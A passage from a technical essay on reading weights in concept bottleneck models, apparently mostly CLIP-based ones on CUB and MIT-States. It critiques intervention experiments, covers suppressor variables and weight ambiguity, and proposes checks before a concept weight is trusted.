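More generally, let c_j be the true value of concept j, and suppose that its score is s_j = b_j + γ_j c_j, where γ_j is the gap between presence and absence. If a_k is the constant for class k, the classifier has learned to use

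logit_k = Σ_j w_kj γ_j c_j + Σ_j w_kj b_j + a_k

Replacing each score with c_j turns this into

logit_k = Σ_j w_kj c_j + a_k

The intervention removes a constant that differs between classes, and it changes the balance between concepts whose gaps differ in size. Using each concept's average scores for photographs with and without that concept, here 0.26 and 0.22, would fix both problems.

Yun and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of well-calibrated scores may not hold. In their example, one model gives 1 for a true colour and 0 for a false one, while another gives 0.8 and 0.2. Classifiers trained on either model's scores could learn the same weights and get the same result after intervention, even though the first model's scores are better. So the test can miss a real difference between models as well as find a fault that isn't there.

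The partial intervention has the same weakness. Yun and colleagues conclude from its higher accuracy that the classifiers use the scores of attributes the bird doesn't have. The two interventions treat the true attributes identically, so their logits differ only by

Σ w_kj s_j, summed over the attributes that the species lacks

They are right that this sum restores information from the photograph, but it also restores most of the missing constant. Either change could have caused the rise from 8.0% to 32.9%.

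ViLT and ALBEF also collapse on CUB, even though their scores come from a part of the network trained to judge whether an image and a text match, rather than from a cosine. The narrow range of cosines therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless ViLT's and ALBEF's scores have a similar problem.

The results for different sizes of CLIP are more suspicious. On MIT-States, the AUC after full intervention was 7.9 for ResNet-50, 30.0 for ViT-B/32 and 8.2 for the much larger ViT-L/14. Yet ViT-L/14 had the best AUC of the three on its own scores. Yun and colleagues conclude that larger models don't capture the concepts better. But it would be strange for ViT-L/14 to represent concepts so much worse than ViT-B/32, and a difference in the scale of the scores could produce the same drop.

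### What the label-trained classifier can settle

Comparing weights avoids part of the problem because it doesn't put 0s and 1s into the classifier, but it is open to a different objection. To tell species apart, a classifier needs only the attributes that distinguish them. If eight of a species' 20 attributes are enough to identify it, a good classifier might ignore the other 12, and a match of about 40% would be no cause for concern.

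The results from the label-trained classifier partly weaken this objection. That classifier also needed only the distinguishing attributes, but 96.5% of its top weights were on true attributes. A classifier of this kind can therefore recover nearly the whole list of true attributes when its inputs are accurate.

However, those inputs were cleaner than any detector's output. With class-level labels, the classifier had at most 200 different inputs to learn from. Even accurate scores would vary between photographs, lie in a narrower range and sometimes be wrong, all of which could change the weights.

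A fairer comparison would train a classifier on the true attributes after compressing them to the range of CLIP's scores and adding random errors until each concept had an AUC of, say, 0.9. If about 96% of the classifier's top weights still fell on true attributes, misnamed scores would be the likely cause of CLIP's 37.6%. If the share fell to 40%, CLIP's 37.6% would be little evidence that its scores are misnamed. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, or a repeat of the CUB experiment with a newer image-text model.

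### The opposite swap

Yun and colleagues put true concepts into a learned classifier. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues did the reverse in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), putting learned concept values into the correct classifier. They used Elements, a set of generated pictures of objects that each have a shape, a colour and a texture. These three properties define the 36 classes, so the correct rule for turning concepts into classes is known.

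Label-free models were trained with concept labels from different sources, alongside VLG-CBM, which uses Grounding DINO. DINOv3 in the table is another image model used to produce labels. The last two columns give the class accuracy of the classifier learned in training and of the correct rule, both applied to the same concept values.

| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Learned classifier | Correct rule |
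|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% randomly wrong | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

With CLIP's labels, the learned classifier is almost perfect, but the correct rule fails nearly half the time on the same values. The learned weights must therefore compensate for errors in those labels, as the weights 5 and −4 do in the bird example. They don't measure the importance of the named shapes, colours and textures.

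The concept accuracies are harder to compare, because a model that always answers "absent" can score well. This probably explains how Grounding DINO reaches 0.85 while the correct rule does little better than guessing (0.03). Schmalwasser and colleagues report that Grounding DINO struggled to detect the concepts at all.

The row with random errors is important because it separates noise from misnaming. Let c̃(x) be the label supplied for image x, c*(x) the true one and f(x) the image features. Under standard assumptions about the loss, training on the supplied labels gives the same concept values as training on the true ones if

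average of [c̃(x) − c*(x)] f(x) = 0

Random mistakes approximately satisfy this condition because they are unrelated to the image features and cancel out over many images. Mistakes that correlate with something in the picture don't cancel out, so if a model labels every picture of water as containing a boat, training will make the value called "boat" respond to water.

This result doesn't replace the control missing from Yun and colleagues' experiment. Here the random errors are in the training labels and average out before the classifier receives the concept values. A classifier that uses CLIP's scores directly receives whatever errors they contain for every photograph.

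The images in Elements, geometric shapes on a white background, also differ greatly from CLIP's training images, so the figure of 0.54 can't be transferred to birds. The experiment does show that a nearly perfect classifier can have weights that make sense only when you account for the errors in its concepts.

### Problems that accurate scores would share

The classifier's weights would be difficult to interpret even if every score detected exactly the concept it is named after, so better concept scores can't solve the following problems.

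The size of a weight depends on the scale of its score. If the "yellow throat" score varies by 0.04 between photographs and the "long bill" score by 0.01, "long bill" needs a weight four times as large to have the same effect. Standardising the scores removes this difference, as does comparing w_kj σ_j, where σ_j is the standard deviation of score j.

A weight for one class also means little without the weights for the others. Suppose "yellow throat" has weights of 2, 0 and 0 for three species. Subtracting 2 from each gives 0, −2 and −2, and every prediction stays the same because the logits of all three species change by the same amount. But a yellow throat is evidence for the first species under the original weights, while under the new ones it is irrelevant to that species and counts against the other two. The penalty used in training determines which version appears. Among these equivalent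 sets of weights, a penalty on the absolute values is smallest at 2, 0 and 0, while a penalty on the squares is smallest at 1.33, −0.67 and −0.67.

A concept with zero weight for the predicted class can therefore still affect the prediction. In *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) counted the concepts that affect the logit of at least one class for a given photograph. On CUB, these made up 98.66% of all concepts in VLG-CBM, which was limited to an average of five concepts per class, and 99.95% in the label-free model. A list of five concepts for the predicted species omits those that affected the prediction only by lowering other species' logits.

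Correlated concepts also make the weights ambiguous. Suppose the scores for "black wing" and "black back" are accurate and equal for every bird in the training set. The weight pairs (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (5, −3) all give the same predictions. A penalty on the squares of the weights selects (1, 1), but a penalty on their absolute values is the same for the first three pairs, so small accidents in the data determine which concept looks important. Sparse classifiers use the absolute-value penalty because it sets many weights to zero.

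Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, show how much explanations can vary even with human-annotated concepts. They trained ten models on CUB that differed only in their random starting values and kept those with nearly the same accuracy on both concepts and species. They listed each model's ten most important concepts, and the combined list had 51 entries. It would have had ten if the models had agreed. With a training method that encourages the models to differ, it had 63.

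In their AwA2 examples, one model identified beavers mainly by what they lack, such as stripes, while another gave positive weight to "chewteeth" and "small". The concept predictions behind both explanations were correct, but the explanations differ because there are several good ways to recognise a beaver. Neither list is therefore the definitive set of important concepts.

### Large weights on irrelevant concepts

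A score can also receive a large weight without being related to the class. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls such a variable a *suppressor*. In its medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a model may still need age to correct the blood pressure reading. Age then has a substantial weight even though age alone carries no information about the disease. In photographs, lighting or weather can be a suppressor.

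*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the smallest example, which has the same structure as the red wing example. One input is the signal plus a disturbance, x₁ = s + d, and the other is the disturbance alone, x₂ = d. The weights 1 and −1 recover the signal exactly. Someone who reads these weights as importance would conclude that the two inputs matter equally, although x₂ contains none of the signal.

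In the bird example, the score s₂ is a suppressor. It is uncorrelated with the species because both kinds of wing are equally common in front of both backgrounds. If s₂ were accurately named "green background", it would still be a suppressor, but its negative weight would make sense as a correction for the background's effect on the other score. Because it is named "green belly", reading the weight as concept importance leads to a false claim about the bird.

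Haufe and colleagues proposed an alternative to reading weights in 2014. As *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes it, the method uses the covariance between each input and the model's output:

p_j = Cov(s_j, logit_k)

In the example, the logit is r, which has a variance of 0.25. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 for "red wing" and zero for "green belly", so the explanation assigns no importance to the suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) also finds that weights tend to highlight suppressors, while these covariances do not.

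However, the covariance measures which scores rise and fall with the output, so a score with a weight of zero can have a high covariance if it resembles one that the classifier uses. It also doesn't test whether a score detects the concept it is named after, so a reader can't tell from the value 0.05 that the "red wing" score follows the background more than the wing.

More elaborate measures of importance don't fix the names either. The pipeline in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a version of SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from its inputs, and applies it to the concepts. For a linear classifier, the usual form of SHAP gives

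w_kj (s_j − average of s_j)

when it treats the scores as independent. This is the formula behind the table of red-winged birds, so it would produce the same false explanation.

### What a weight does report

A weight is the effect of changing one score while the others stay fixed. It is evidence that the classifier relies on that score, but not that it relies on the property the phrase describes.

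Even the reliance on a score can be hard to translate into a change in the picture, because a real change usually affects several scores at once. The logit then changes by

Δlogit_k = Σ_j w_kj Δs_j

In the example, turning a black wing red raises the "red wing" score by 0.2 and the logit by 5 × 0.2 = 1. Turning a grey background green raises the "red wing" score by 0.8 and the other score by 1, so the logit changes by 5 × 0.8 − 4 × 1 = 0. The classifier as a whole therefore depends on the wing and not on the background, which neither weight shows by itself.

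Another test removes concepts from the calculation, but it measures reliance on scores in the same limited sense. Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) subtract the largest concept contributions from a class's logit and measure how far the logit falls. If the model adds up its contributions, the logit falls by the sum of those removed. This confirms that the explanation uses the same numbers as the model, but randomly reassigning the phrases to the scores would not change the result.

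Classification accuracy is also a poor check on importance. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja examined methods that explain an existing network with automatically discovered concepts. They took a perfect explanation of a network trained on everyday objects and replaced its importance values with random ones, keeping the concept directions. The explanation still predicted the network's top class for 97.5% of the images, but the rank correlation between its class scores and the network's fell from 1.00 to 0.13. Concept bottleneck models differ because their weights are part of the model itself, but the result is still a reason not to trust a list of important concepts just because it leads to the right class.

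### Checks to make before reading a weight

The checks should begin with the score, since no analysis of the weights can correct a wrong name. The problem is still current in 2026, when *CHOQOLATE* describes CLIP-based models as suffering from "concept unfaithfulness", meaning that individual concepts don't reflect what they denote. For a weight on "red wing", a careful reader of the classifier would proceed as follows:

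1. Measure the AUC of the score on image-level labels, using photographs of the same species where possible. If it is near 0.5, the weight says nothing about red wings, whatever its size.
2. Compare photographs that differ in the wing but not in the background, and others that differ in the background but not in the wing. In the example, the score changes by 0.2 in one case and 0.8 in the other, which exposes the wrong name immediately.
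3. Put the scores on a common scale and compare the weights for the predicted species with those for its closest rivals. For species k and m, the relevant quantity is (w_kj − w_mj) σ_j.
4. Train the classifier again on different samples of the photographs and with different strengths of the penalty. If "red wing" is important in some versions and absent from others that are equally accurate, its weight is partly an accident.
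5. Replace the score with its average for photographs that do or don't show a red wing, depending on what the photograph really shows. If correct information makes the predictions worse, the classifier has probably learned to use the score for something else.

The fourth check has a long history in statistics. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) describes work by Meinshausen and Bühlmann, who refitted models to altered samples with varying penalties to see which variables were selected consistently. But stability alone isn't enough, because if CLIP always confuses red wings with green backgrounds, "red wing" may receive the same large weight in every refitted model.

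The fifth check should not use zero as the value for an absent concept. Kumar and Ahuja object to this common practice because zero may not mean absence, and because it can give the model inputs unlike those it normally receives. Both objections apply to CLIP, whose score for an absent concept might be 0.22.

When an explanation shows only a few concepts, it is also worth calculating how much of the decision they account for. Suppose the winning species leads its closest rival by 3.0 and the five displayed concepts contribute 0.9 of that lead. The explanation then covers 30% of the lead, and the other 70% comes from concepts the user never sees. Schrodi and colleagues found that nearly all concepts affect each prediction on CUB, which makes this a realistic concern even for a classifier with only five weights per species.
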